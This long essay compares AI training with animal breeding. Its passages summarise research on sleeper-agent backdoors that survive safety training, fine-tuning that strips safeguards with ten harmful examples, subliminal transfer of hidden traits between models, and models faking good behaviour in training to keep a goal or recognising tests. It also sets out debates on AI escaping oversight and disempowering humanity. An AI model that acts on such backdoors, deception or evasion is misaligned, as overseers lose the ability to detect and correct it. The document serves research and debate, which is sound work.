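
| Starting weight | Total error before fine-tuning | Error on A after one step | Error on B after one step | Total after one step |
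|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (lowest error before) | 45 | 32.8 | 0.05 | 32.9 |
| 1 (lowest error after) | 365 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The starting weight that is eight times worse before fine-tuning is eight times better after one step. Task B has a steep slope, so one step covers nine-tenths of the distance to its best weight, while a step on task A covers only a tenth. It is therefore better to start close to A's best weight and leave B to fine-tuning. Similarly, Hinton and Nowlan's population lost the wrong connections, which learning could not repair, and kept the ? genes, which learning could set.

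MAML suits small networks and short training. For a large language model, the program would have to work out how changing billions of starting weights affects the end of a long fine-tuning run, which takes a lot of computation even with approximations. Developers can come closer to breeding by fine-tuning several base models and building on whichever gives the best result, but computing time limits the number of candidates. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used about 20,000 hours on H100 graphics processors for each of its base models, which had only 6.9 billion weights. Ten candidates would take 200,000 hours, and the best would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

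The simulations also suggest that candidates should not be scored too late. If long fine-tuning brings them all to nearly the same score, the developer learns little about the base models, just as 1,000 guesses hid the differences between genes. A short, standard round of fine-tuning might distinguish the base models better.

### Dispositions that survive fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues tested whether a base model's tendencies last through later training. They pretrained models on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on the ordinary mixture and another on a version with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

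They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, for example whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in one set of questions but not those in the other. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios not covered |
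|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same fine-tuning, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Most of the difference between the ordinary model and the one given the well-behaved documents remained. When a system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time on the covered scenarios, compared with 9 per cent for the model given the well-behaved documents.

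However, the safety examples used in fine-tuning mostly concerned harmful requests and toxic language, while the test scenarios concerned deception and power-seeking. Fine-tuning aimed at the tested behaviour might have closed more of the gap. The models were also small, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once. Choosing between two written options is a limited test of what a model would do with real tools. They also did not use reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training at leading companies.

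Choosing a base model by its score before fine-tuning can mean rejecting the one that would do better afterwards. The model pretrained on documents depicting bad behaviour was the worst before fine-tuning, but afterwards it chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier for later training to target if the model was exposed to it early.

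The extra documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning. They also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points, from 49 per cent.

Tice and colleagues propose another possible benefit, which they did not test. A model that recognises it is in training might behave well only to keep a goal it has already acquired, so later training would fail to remove that goal. If pretraining starts the model close to the intended values, fine-tuning has less time to instil a wrong goal.

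### How easily fine-tuned behaviour is lost

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2025) reports that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when trained further. Good behaviour from fine-tuning declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the model neared its pretrained state. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. The paper's theory treats training as data compression, and under it further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset more than what it learned from a large one. In Tice's experiment, fine-tuning used about 4 billion tokens of conversation, less than 1 per cent of the pretraining total.

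Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though less. Fine-tuning can remove unwanted behaviour just as easily. OpenAI, for example, realigned a misaligned model with a few hundred harmless examples.

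But some behaviours learned in fine-tuning survive later training. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Later training can change a behaviour only if its examples bring that behaviour out or happen to affect the weights that produce it, and safety training that never mentions 2024 may do neither.

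Trained animals can also drift back towards older dispositions. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), Keller and Marian Breland described pigs they had taught to carry large wooden coins to a box for food. The pigs learned quickly, but after some weeks or months they began dropping the coins and rooting at them with their snouts, even though this delayed the food. The pigs were still being rewarded for the trained behaviour, whereas a language model usually loses its fine-tuning because somebody trains it on something else.

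### Pretraining as upbringing

The comparison so far treats pretraining as the counterpart of breeding because it comes first and shapes what follows. But pretraining works more like a puppy's upbringing. A single network changes through its own experience and stores particular facts from it, whereas a genome can't store facts from an individual's life. On this view, the counterpart of the genome is what developers choose before training begins, such as the network's design, the learning rate and the way they draw the starting weights. Developers keep the choices that worked and vary them in the next run, judging each choice by what a network became after learning. Some alignment researchers go further and compare AI training as a whole with human learning instead of evolution.

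The objection is right about the mechanism, so Tice's results show the lasting effect of early experience, like a puppy's contact with people. They are not evidence that anything resembling selection gave the models good dispositions.

Upbringing is also an imperfect comparison. Puppies have a sensitive period for socialisation, roughly from three to twelve weeks of age, and a dog that meets no people in that time may stay fearful of them. Tice and colleagues found no such early window in pretraining. When they added documents showing good behaviour only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, 15.2 per cent of the model's choices were misaligned after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents appeared throughout, although the late version used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

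Making changes late in pretraining also reduces the compute needed for selection. Training ten variants of the last stage from one checkpoint would add about 10 billion tokens to the 550 billion, or less than 2 per cent. A developer could fine-tune all ten briefly and keep the one that responded best. Like littermates, though, the candidates would all inherit any fault from the 99 per cent of pretraining that they share.

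## What one model generation passes to the next

Littermates share their parents' faults, and a fault can spread through a whole breed if one parent is popular enough. Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, a Holstein bull born in 1962, carried a lethal gene that the UC Davis geneticist Harris Lewin helped trace back to him. According to UC Davis, Chief fathered 16,000 cows and had half a million granddaughters and over 2 million great-granddaughters. Breeders used his sons heavily too, and by 2016 his chromosomes accounted for almost 14 per cent of the genome of American Holsteins.

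### A lethal gene from a good bull

Chief had one faulty copy of APAF1, a gene that embryos need to develop a nervous system. Cattle with one faulty copy are healthy, but an embryo with two dies, usually between 60 and 200 days into the pregnancy (Gozdek, Mucha and colleagues, 2024, *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle*). Farmers saw only a lost pregnancy, which has many other possible causes.

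Researchers at the US Department of Agriculture found the fault in marker data from more than 78,000 Holsteins, collected for genomic selection. One stretch of chromosome 5 was common enough that some animals should have inherited it from both parents, but none had. The researchers used pedigrees to trace it back to Chief. Lewin's group had already sequenced the DNA of Chief and a carrier son, and within a day it found a mutation that cuts off about half of the APAF1 protein. Among 246,773 Holsteins tested later, 5,299 had one copy of the mutation and none had two, though about 28 should have had two if it were harmless.

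The often-quoted figure of half a million lost pregnancies is calculated from the assumption that 4.5 per cent of parents were carriers. The chance that an embryo received the faulty copy from both parents was then 0.0225 × 0.0225, or about 1 in 2,000. With 30 million cows worldwide, that gives about 15,000 losses a year and 525,000 in 35 years. At 800 dollars each, the losses cost about 420 million dollars.

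The same analysis values the extra milk from Chief's genes at 30 billion dollars, about 70 times the loss. This overstates his contribution, because it compares him with an average bull of 1962, and breeders without Chief would have used the next best bull. It also leaves out the cost of the extra feed. But even if another bull could have supplied nine-tenths of the gain, the remaining 3 billion dollars would be about seven times the loss.

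Breeders could remove the mutation without losing the milk. According to Gozdek and colleagues, carriers performed no better than other cows, and the milk yield predicted from their DNA was slightly lower, so the mutation spread only because Chief's other genes were good. Many of his descendants have the good genes without the faulty one. Albertino, Albuquerque and colleagues (2022), in *Allele Frequency of APAF1 Mutation in Holstein Cattle in Brazil*, tested 38 breeding bulls. Of these, 33 were descended from Chief and none had the mutation. In the United States, the share of carriers fell from more than 8 per cent in the 1980s and 1990s to 2 per cent in 2015.

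Other lethal genes spread through popular Holstein bulls in the same way. Casas and Kehrli (2016), in *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health*, report that a variant causing malformed spines reached frequencies of 20 to 30 per cent in many countries before a test existed. Another variant leaves calves unable to fight infection, but DNA testing almost eliminated that disease within five years without lowering the breed's productivity.

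### Five routes between models

Chief passed on only his genes, and a guide dog's puppies inherit none of its training. An AI developer can pass on everything a model has learned, by several routes:

| Route | What the later model receives | Nearest counterpart in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | All the earlier model's weights, including any behaviour nobody has tested | None; it would be like cloning a trained dog with its memories |
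| Distillation and synthetic data | Whatever the earlier model's outputs carry | A puppy copying an older dog |
| Model-written feedback | The earlier model's preferences among possible answers | A trainer deciding which behaviour to reward |
| Merging | An average of several models' weights | Crossbreeding, except that genes do not average |
| Text about earlier models | Descriptions of how AI systems behave | None |

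Distillation and feedback now matter at many points in development. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models write training data, filter pretraining text, label preferences and judge the outputs of other models.

A warm start is the most complete form of inheritance. Developers can train an unwanted trait out of the new model, but the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training that never included their trigger. If OpenAI built a later model on the shelved GPT-6.1, it would have had to correct every important fault, including any its tests had missed.

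Distillation may be safer than reusing a teacher's weights, because a student that starts from other weights gets only the teacher's outputs. If a teacher misbehaves only when the prompt mentions 2024, and no prompt does, its outputs will contain no examples of the misbehavior. Developers can also remove objectionable outputs before training the student. However, some traits pass to the student through outputs that have no visible connection with them.

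Text about earlier models has a weaker but broader influence. Tice and colleagues improved their models with synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, so their experiment does not show how much the real public record of one model's misbehaviour affects its successors.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the hidden route in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their main experiment had five steps:

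1. Give a "teacher" model a bias, for example with a system prompt saying that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue lists of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often acquired the teacher's preference, even though it had trained only on numbers the teacher wrote. The effect also appeared when the student trained on the teacher's code or reasoning, and a misaligned teacher could pass on misalignment. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student had unrelated base models.

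They proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. Let J be the table of how much each output on the student's training prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. If the student starts from the base model and the error is the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, one small step of gradient descent changes its weights by an amount proportional to:

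JᵀJΔ

The dot product of this change and the teacher's change is the squared length of JΔ, which is never negative. So the student's step never points away from the teacher, and it points partly towards the teacher whenever their outputs differ, whatever the prompts are about.

A network with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Suppose the teacher and student both start with a = b = 0, their preference for owls equals a, and their answer to a number prompt equals a + 2b. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 1, so its answer to the number prompt also becomes 1. When the student is trained to give the same answer, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the answer. The student ends with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, so it gains a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls. If the student also trains on a second prompt, whose answer is 2a − b, only a = 1 and b =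 0 match the teacher on both prompts, and the student acquires the whole preference. But in an unrelated network, the answer to the first prompt might be 2b − a. Training that network to match the teacher's 1 would lower a, and so its preference for owls, to −0.2.

The theorem covers only one small step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect persists over the many steps that training takes. They used a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three that had no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same random weights and learned to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs, seeing only images of random noise. It then classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

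At most steps, the direction that improved the student's match to the teacher's meaningless outputs also pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, but the student matched the teacher's three outputs just as well. Developers could not easily use this as a safeguard, since they would need to know which trait to remove. A penalty for departing from the original model early in training, which earlier work had recommended, lowered accuracy only to 49 per cent.

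*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the effect in language models comes from one direction in the activations, the average shift that the system prompt causes in the teacher. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer, and adding it in place of the system prompt was enough to produce transfer. Some animals, including raccoons and giraffes, did not transfer, and their directions did not change the base model's preferences either. A complicated trait that no single direction captures may therefore be harder to pass on this way.

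### A disputed effect

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect was fragile. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model with less computation by leaving its original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the add-on can change each table of weights. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

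The effect also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. With that prompt, 98 per cent of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves after training, up from 9 per cent before. With Qwen's own prompt, only 1 per cent of the trained model's answers mentioned them.

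Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but chose the best learning rate for each rank. Transfer was then no longer weaker at low ranks, and it fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time. A student trained on all its weights did so 3 per cent of the time, though this full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference with far more data. More distinct lists strengthened transfer, as in the two-weight example, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect.

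The effect therefore no longer appears to be an artefact of LoRA, but its dependence on the prompt still matters because a developer could test the student under a different prompt from the one used in training and find no sign of the trait. Feng and colleagues also found students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher's trait can surface in the student as a different trait, much like a correlated response in breeding.

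Penalties that keep a model close to its starting weights also strengthened transfer in Feng's experiments. Such penalties prevented reward hacking in the conciseness test, so a developer can't assume that a safeguard against one side effect will limit another.

### Relatives and strangers

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how closely related teacher and student must be. They used families of small open models whose developers had varied one ingredient at a time, such as the random starting weights or the order of the pretraining data. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any comparison student trained on unbiased numbers did. The table gives results for Pythia models, most with 160 million weights, and for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models, which have different designs.

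| Relationship between teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

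Every row was statistically distinguishable from chance, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary for transfer. But it greatly affected the strength of the transfer, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the students' general language ability.

Part of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in three Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding identical random noise to the weights of teacher and student strengthened transfer, which suggests that chance features shared by their weights carry much of the rest.

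Students unrelated to the teacher were much less protected from picking up its animal preference when they learned from its full set of probabilities for each next token instead of its written text. In this form of distillation, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Excluding animal names from the training error sharply reduced the transfer, so much of the signal was the probability the teacher gave to the animal's name, even in text where that name never appeared.

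DeepSeek trained R1 partly on the best outputs of an intermediate version built on the same base model, so the condition for strong subliminal transfer was met. In January 2025 it also released smaller models made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on R1's written answers. Any hidden transfer to these models would probably have been weaker, because their bases differed from R1's. Neither case is evidence that an unwanted trait was passed on.

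Ordinary text can carry a trait between unrelated models more easily than numbers can. In an experiment called phantom transfer, one teacher model that favoured the United Kingdom answered everyday questions, and filters removed every answer that mentioned the country. Students from other model families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Later work found that the answers contained subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models could often identify, so careful reading offers some protection.

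### Bias in the choice of examples

A model can pass on a bias without writing anything. Feng and colleagues studied a method called logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of answer pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The method measures how much a biasing system prompt raises the teacher model's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and keeps the pairs with the largest increase. A student trained to favour the preferred answers in those pairs can acquire the bias.

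This is close to breeding, because the only thing passed on is a choice among existing examples. Checking who wrote the training data is therefore not enough, since an earlier model that filtered the data or labelled the preferences may have a bias that affects which examples the next model learns from. The experiment is an extreme case, because the researchers selected pairs specifically to convey one bias. A grader with a mild preference would select far less sharply, but over far more data.

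### Model collapse

Subliminal learning takes place between one teacher and one student. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model over many generations, each time on text that the previous version had written. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

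*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which common forms of expression become more common, rare ones disappear, and the outputs become more alike. In theory, if each model trains only on its predecessor's outputs, later models eventually produce only a single output. Each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its share at the start. Genetic drift in a closed herd follows the same rule, since a variant that makes up a tenth of the gene copies and has no effect on fitness has a one in ten chance of eventually replacing all the others.

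Drift alone would reduce diversity slowly. A model that learned frequencies perfectly from a million independent documents would lose about a millionth of their diversity per generation, but experimenters have seen collapse within a few generations. Xie and Hu attribute the collapse to errors in learning as well as to sampling. They also note that settings which favour a model's most probable outputs remove rare ones, which in breeding terms is selection for common traits.

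The remedy is to keep human text in the training data. Suppose every model uses a rare construction half as often as its training data did. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the construction is about a thousand times rarer after ten generations. If half of every training set is the original human text, the construction's frequency in the training data settles at two-thirds of its original level. If a tenth is human text, it settles at 18 per cent. Breeders can do something similar by using frozen semen from bulls of earlier generations.

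Researchers now mostly treat collapse as a risk of reusing synthetic data carelessly. Xie and Hu report that collapse is inevitable without real data, and that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data stays stable if the synthetic share is below a limit that depends on the task. They also call collapse generally irreversible, which is true for a line of models whose original data is lost, but a developer who kept the data and an earlier checkpoint could start again. Developers also seldom reuse outputs indiscriminately. Checking whether a synthetic answer is correct adds information that the model did not supply, although it doesn't restore the variety the model has lost.

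It remains an open question, as Xie and Hu note, whether a subliminal trait survives several rounds of distillation.

### Merged weights

Merging models is the closest AI equivalent of having two parents. A developer fine-tunes several copies of one base model for different purposes, then averages their weights, hoping to combine their skills. This can work well, as it did when Hoy and colleagues merged their evolution-strategy and GRPO models. Averaging usually fails for networks trained from different random starting weights, because they implement the same function in different parts of the network.

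A merged model inherits by blending, as many of Darwin's contemporaries thought animals did. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that if offspring were the average of their parents, a rare new variant would be diluted by half in each generation and would soon disappear. Genes do not blend, so Chief's mutation could pass intact through healthy carriers for fifty years.

Merging models by averaging their weights dilutes any fault or useful skill that only one parent has. If one of four merged models has learned a bad habit, the average contains a quarter of the weight change that produced it, which may be too little to affect the merged model's behaviour. A fault that all four models inherited from their common base stays at full strength.

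### Many models from few founders

Most dairy breeds began with a small number of animals, and sixty years of artificial insemination from a few elite bulls further reduced their genetic diversity. The models that most developers use also come from a few base models, because pretraining is so expensive that smaller companies and researchers usually fine-tune a released model, such as one of the Qwen or Llama models.

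Inbreeding harms animals mainly because related parents are more likely to give their offspring two copies of the same faulty gene. A network has only one copy of each weight, so no second copy can mask a fault, and a fault in a base model can affect all its descendants straight away. The closer parallel is the loss of variation. A breeder with a herd of near-identical animals has little to select from, and if a company uses one model to check a close relative, both may make the same mistakes. A third problem is that in most of the transfer experiments, hidden traits passed most easily between related models.

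Breeders could trace the APAF1 mutation because they had pedigrees and marker data for tens of thousands of cattle. Developers often do not publish which models wrote, filtered or graded their training data, so an outsider may not know that two models are related. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) tries to find hidden traits without knowing what they are. The researchers use one teacher model to generate several training sets, fine-tune the same base model on each, and record how the weights change. A change that recurs whatever the data are about could point to a trait the teacher passes on every time. The method needs access to the teacher and its base model, which developers have for their own models but rarely for a competitor's.

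## The dispute over breeding as a model for AI alignment

Holstein breeders selecting for milk unknowingly spread a lethal gene. Most writers on AI alignment expect training to have unwanted results too, but they disagree about how bad these will be and whether developers can correct them in time. Part of the disagreement is about which biological process AI training most resembles. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare it to natural selection, Paul Christiano prefers the comparison to animal breeding, and Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes prefer the comparison to learning within one human lifetime.

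### Contraception and natural selection

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. One chapter draws on human evolution, in roughly these steps:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of an organism's genes.
2. The genome did not contain that aim as a concept, so selection produced desires that usually served it, such as desires for sex and sweet food.
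3. Early humans had few ways to satisfy those desires without also helping their genes to spread.
4. Technology supplied other ways, such as contraception and fast food, and people took them.
5. Training will likewise give an AI desires that lead to good behaviour in training, and a powerful AI will find other ways to satisfy them.

Yudkowsky used the contraception example in an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, where he imagined people who care only about their genes and so have no interest in sex with birth control. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares uses food instead, saying that a taste for sugar and fat led early humans to eat healthily until people invented Oreos and Doritos.

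The argument depends on the premise that training can instil any drive that produces the rewarded behaviour during training, even an unintended one. The CoinRun experiment, described in the section on new environments, is direct evidence that this can happen. It also supports the other side, because a small change to the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

Some readers dispute the example of contraception because it is recent and creates new selection for people who want children. Suppose the desire for children has a heritability of 0.25, and that parents, weighted by their number of children, average 0.4 standard deviations above the population. By the breeder's equation, the desire would rise by 0.1 standard deviations per generation, so a rise of one standard deviation would take ten generations, or nearly three centuries. Natural selection might therefore eventually close the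 gap between what people want and what spreads their genes, but the argument only requires that the gap last long enough to do damage.

A defender of the book argues in an online discussion that the analogy shows only that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated. The book's conclusion also depends on the claims that developers will miss some of the complications, that they will fail to fix others, and that some will appear only after an AI has reflected for a long time or built other AIs. Breeding is more relevant to these claims than to the analogy, because much of a breeder's work is finding and correcting faults.

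### Why evolved friendliness might not carry over

Natural selection also produced people who love their friends, which might seem a reason for optimism about AI alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They argue that a small genome could not encode a complete guide to lying, and that early humans had to look honest before they were clever enough to know when lying was safe. Genes that made people into real friends were therefore a simple way to make them look like good friends.

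Gradient descent adjusts every weight and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so in their view it can produce friendly text without making the model friendly. They add that a language model can predict what drunk people say without becoming drunk. Evolution has rarely produced human-like friendliness. Male lions, for example, routinely kill other males' cubs.

This argument depends on gradient descent favoring simple solutions much less than selection on a genome does. The evidence, covered in the section on genomes and weights, is mixed. Simulated animals with compressed genomes avoided the odd tricks that ordinary training often found, but ordinary networks are also strongly biased toward simple functions. The argument also depends on real friendliness being simpler to encode than a convincing imitation, which nobody has tested.

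The experiments on emergent misalignment complicate the comparison with drunkenness because they suggest that fine-tuning strengthens characters a model already has. If so, developers do not have to create a friendly character from nothing, but they still have to make sure it governs the model's behaviour in situations they never tested.

### Christiano's breeding programme

Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to the evolutionary analogy three years before the book. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls natural selection a "relatively weak analogy for ML training", mainly because people can deliberately shape training. He writes that animal breeding would be a better analogy and that it suggests a more tentative conclusion.

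He asks what would happen if somebody bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thinks they would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued the programme, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

Christiano gives no calculation, but the breeder's equation makes the first part of his claim believable. If friendliness had a heritability of 0.4 and breeders chose the friendliest tenth of each sex, the average would rise by 0.7 standard deviations per generation, assuming constant variance. After three generations, the average person would be friendlier than about 98 per cent of the original population.

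The programme also makes the contraception example look different. A breeder who wanted people to go on wanting children could offer contraceptives to every generation and breed from those who chose to have children anyway. Natural selection included no such test before contraceptives existed. But the breeder would have to think of contraceptives before anyone invented them, and would have to judge friendliness by conduct, which people can fake if they know what the breeder rewards.

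Christiano expects the breeding in the thought experiment to fail eventually, and he thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently capable AI might do well in training with any of a wide range of motivations, because doing well preserves its influence.

His comparison relies on people continuing to select as the systems become more capable. Elsewhere in the post, he defends this by arguing that current methods involve no "drastic" jump from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training as intelligence gradually increases. A commenter on the 2025 book objects that the important change is in what an AI can do to the world. A chatbot has few options, while a system that could seize power has many, and developers cannot realistically test it in that position. The commenter compares giving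 it a little power at a time to testing a rebellious general with one battalion, and adds that a staged opportunity to take over might not fool it.

Gradual training only partly answers this objection. An AI's ability may grow slowly, but its first real chance to escape oversight could still come suddenly. Language models have recognised some tests as tests, as described in the section on new environments, which suggests that staging such a chance convincingly would be difficult.

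### Starting from a dog

In the discussion of the book, a commenter asked how MIRI answered Christiano. A MIRI employee gave a personal reply and guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares would be lukewarm about it. The employee first pointed out that tigers' prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so selection for concealment left tigers with a colour conspicuous to humans. The employee expects selection on AI to have similar results, since it acts only on traits developers know to check.

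According to the same reply, breeders have an advantage over AI developers because the core traits of dogs and humans are already fixed. Breeding can change these species only to a limited extent, and in fairly predictable directions. Even so, people who wanted pugs and bulldogs got dogs with breathing problems. Neural networks have no such well-known starting point, so they could differ from what developers want in many more ways.

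Whether this is right depends on how much networks can differ while passing the same tests. The 100 copies of BERT differed widely on unfamiliar questions. A critic in the discussion replied that networks are biased toward simple functions, so training does not pick at random from all the functions that pass the tests. The critic also said that developers can specify billions of examples of what they want, while nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English.

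A second MIRI employee accepted the bias but saw no reason why the simplest function that fits the data should be safe. By then the two sides were fairly close. The critic agreed that alignment is hard, but thought the difficulty lay in choosing the right data. The critic argued that people can get a good idea of what a model will do by looking at its training data, but may lose that ability once AI systems train other systems on generated text faster than anyone can read it. Subliminal learning suggests that reading the text may already not be enough in some cases.

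The lack of a known starting point matters less when a developer fine-tunes a familiar base model, which is more like breeding from a known animal. But developers may have only a year or two to get to know a base model before replacing it, while people have lived with dogs for more than ten thousand years.

### Control over environments and rewards

*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, extends Christiano's comparison. Breeders choose the conditions in which animals live and which behaviour lets them reproduce. Developers similarly choose the pretraining text, the rewards and the tasks for reinforcement learning. The essay therefore argues that it is more useful to ask how well an animal does what its breeder wanted in the conditions the breeder set up, and that it is misleading to judge humans by how well they maximise copies of their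 genes in every possible environment.

By that standard, the essay presents dogs as fairly reassuring. They have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves and strong hormonal responses to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation. But it suggests that a superintelligence with a dog's psychology would probably not be safe, because it might replace humans with ideal owners who loved dogs more and played with them more.

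The essay then gives two reasons gradient descent should do better than breeding. It corrects each weight on each example, whereas a breeder must wait for a useful variant to appear. It can also give a network complicated concepts that a genome cannot easily encode, such as what people would want from a companion. The essay acknowledges that having a concept is different from being motivated by it, but cites models that respond gently to distressed users as evidence that training can connect the two.

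The essay's claim that developers have "complete control over the reward function" is its weak point. Developers choose the reward, but they can reward only what they can measure. OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up ratings and poultry breeders chose to select on individual egg records, and neither got what they wanted. Gradient descent is more efficient than breeding, but this does not help, because it also optimizes for a flawed reward more efficiently. The essay concedes that arguing over analogies can distract from experiments on how trained models behave.

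### Domesticated and feral AI

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems are already subject to natural selection. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit them. Companies produce many models, keep the successful ones and copy their features. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between nations to make people hand over more decisions to AI, and to favour agents that are effective but deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morality.

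In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply that Lewontin's conditions also describe dog breeding. They argue that natural selection produces selfishness when nobody directs it. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are a borderline case, since most choose their own mates. AI is still domesticated in this sense, because OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, and GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild.

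AI that is domesticated in this sense could still be dangerous. An army could develop systems for killing, just as people bred dogs for fighting. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason why selection by companies, customers and regulators should favour a desire for dominance. They point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition. They accept that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor and that engineers understand it much less well. They also note that breeders managed for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked, although some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

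This reply depends on human selectors noticing the traits that matter. Flattery is harder to recognize as a failure than a plane crash, and many users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Breeders who control reproduction can also get results nobody chose, as in Darwin's example of two flocks of Leicester sheep that diverged without their owners intending it.

Boudry and Friederich also consider the argument that an AI could hide its selfishness from its developers. They call it potentially circular, because such an AI would already have to be selfish. Natural selection could explain the selfishness only if it built up over many generations of models and the developers failed to select against it. Such a gradual buildup fits breeding better than gradient descent, since a single fine-tuning run can make a model broadly misaligned. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that their argument does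 not rule out this kind of catastrophe, though they would not call it Darwinian.

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry criticise this account in a 2026 paper on evolvable AI. Boudry quotes and answers the paper in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026). The three researchers distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without human direction. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem scenario. It produced parasites, though only inside a closed system.

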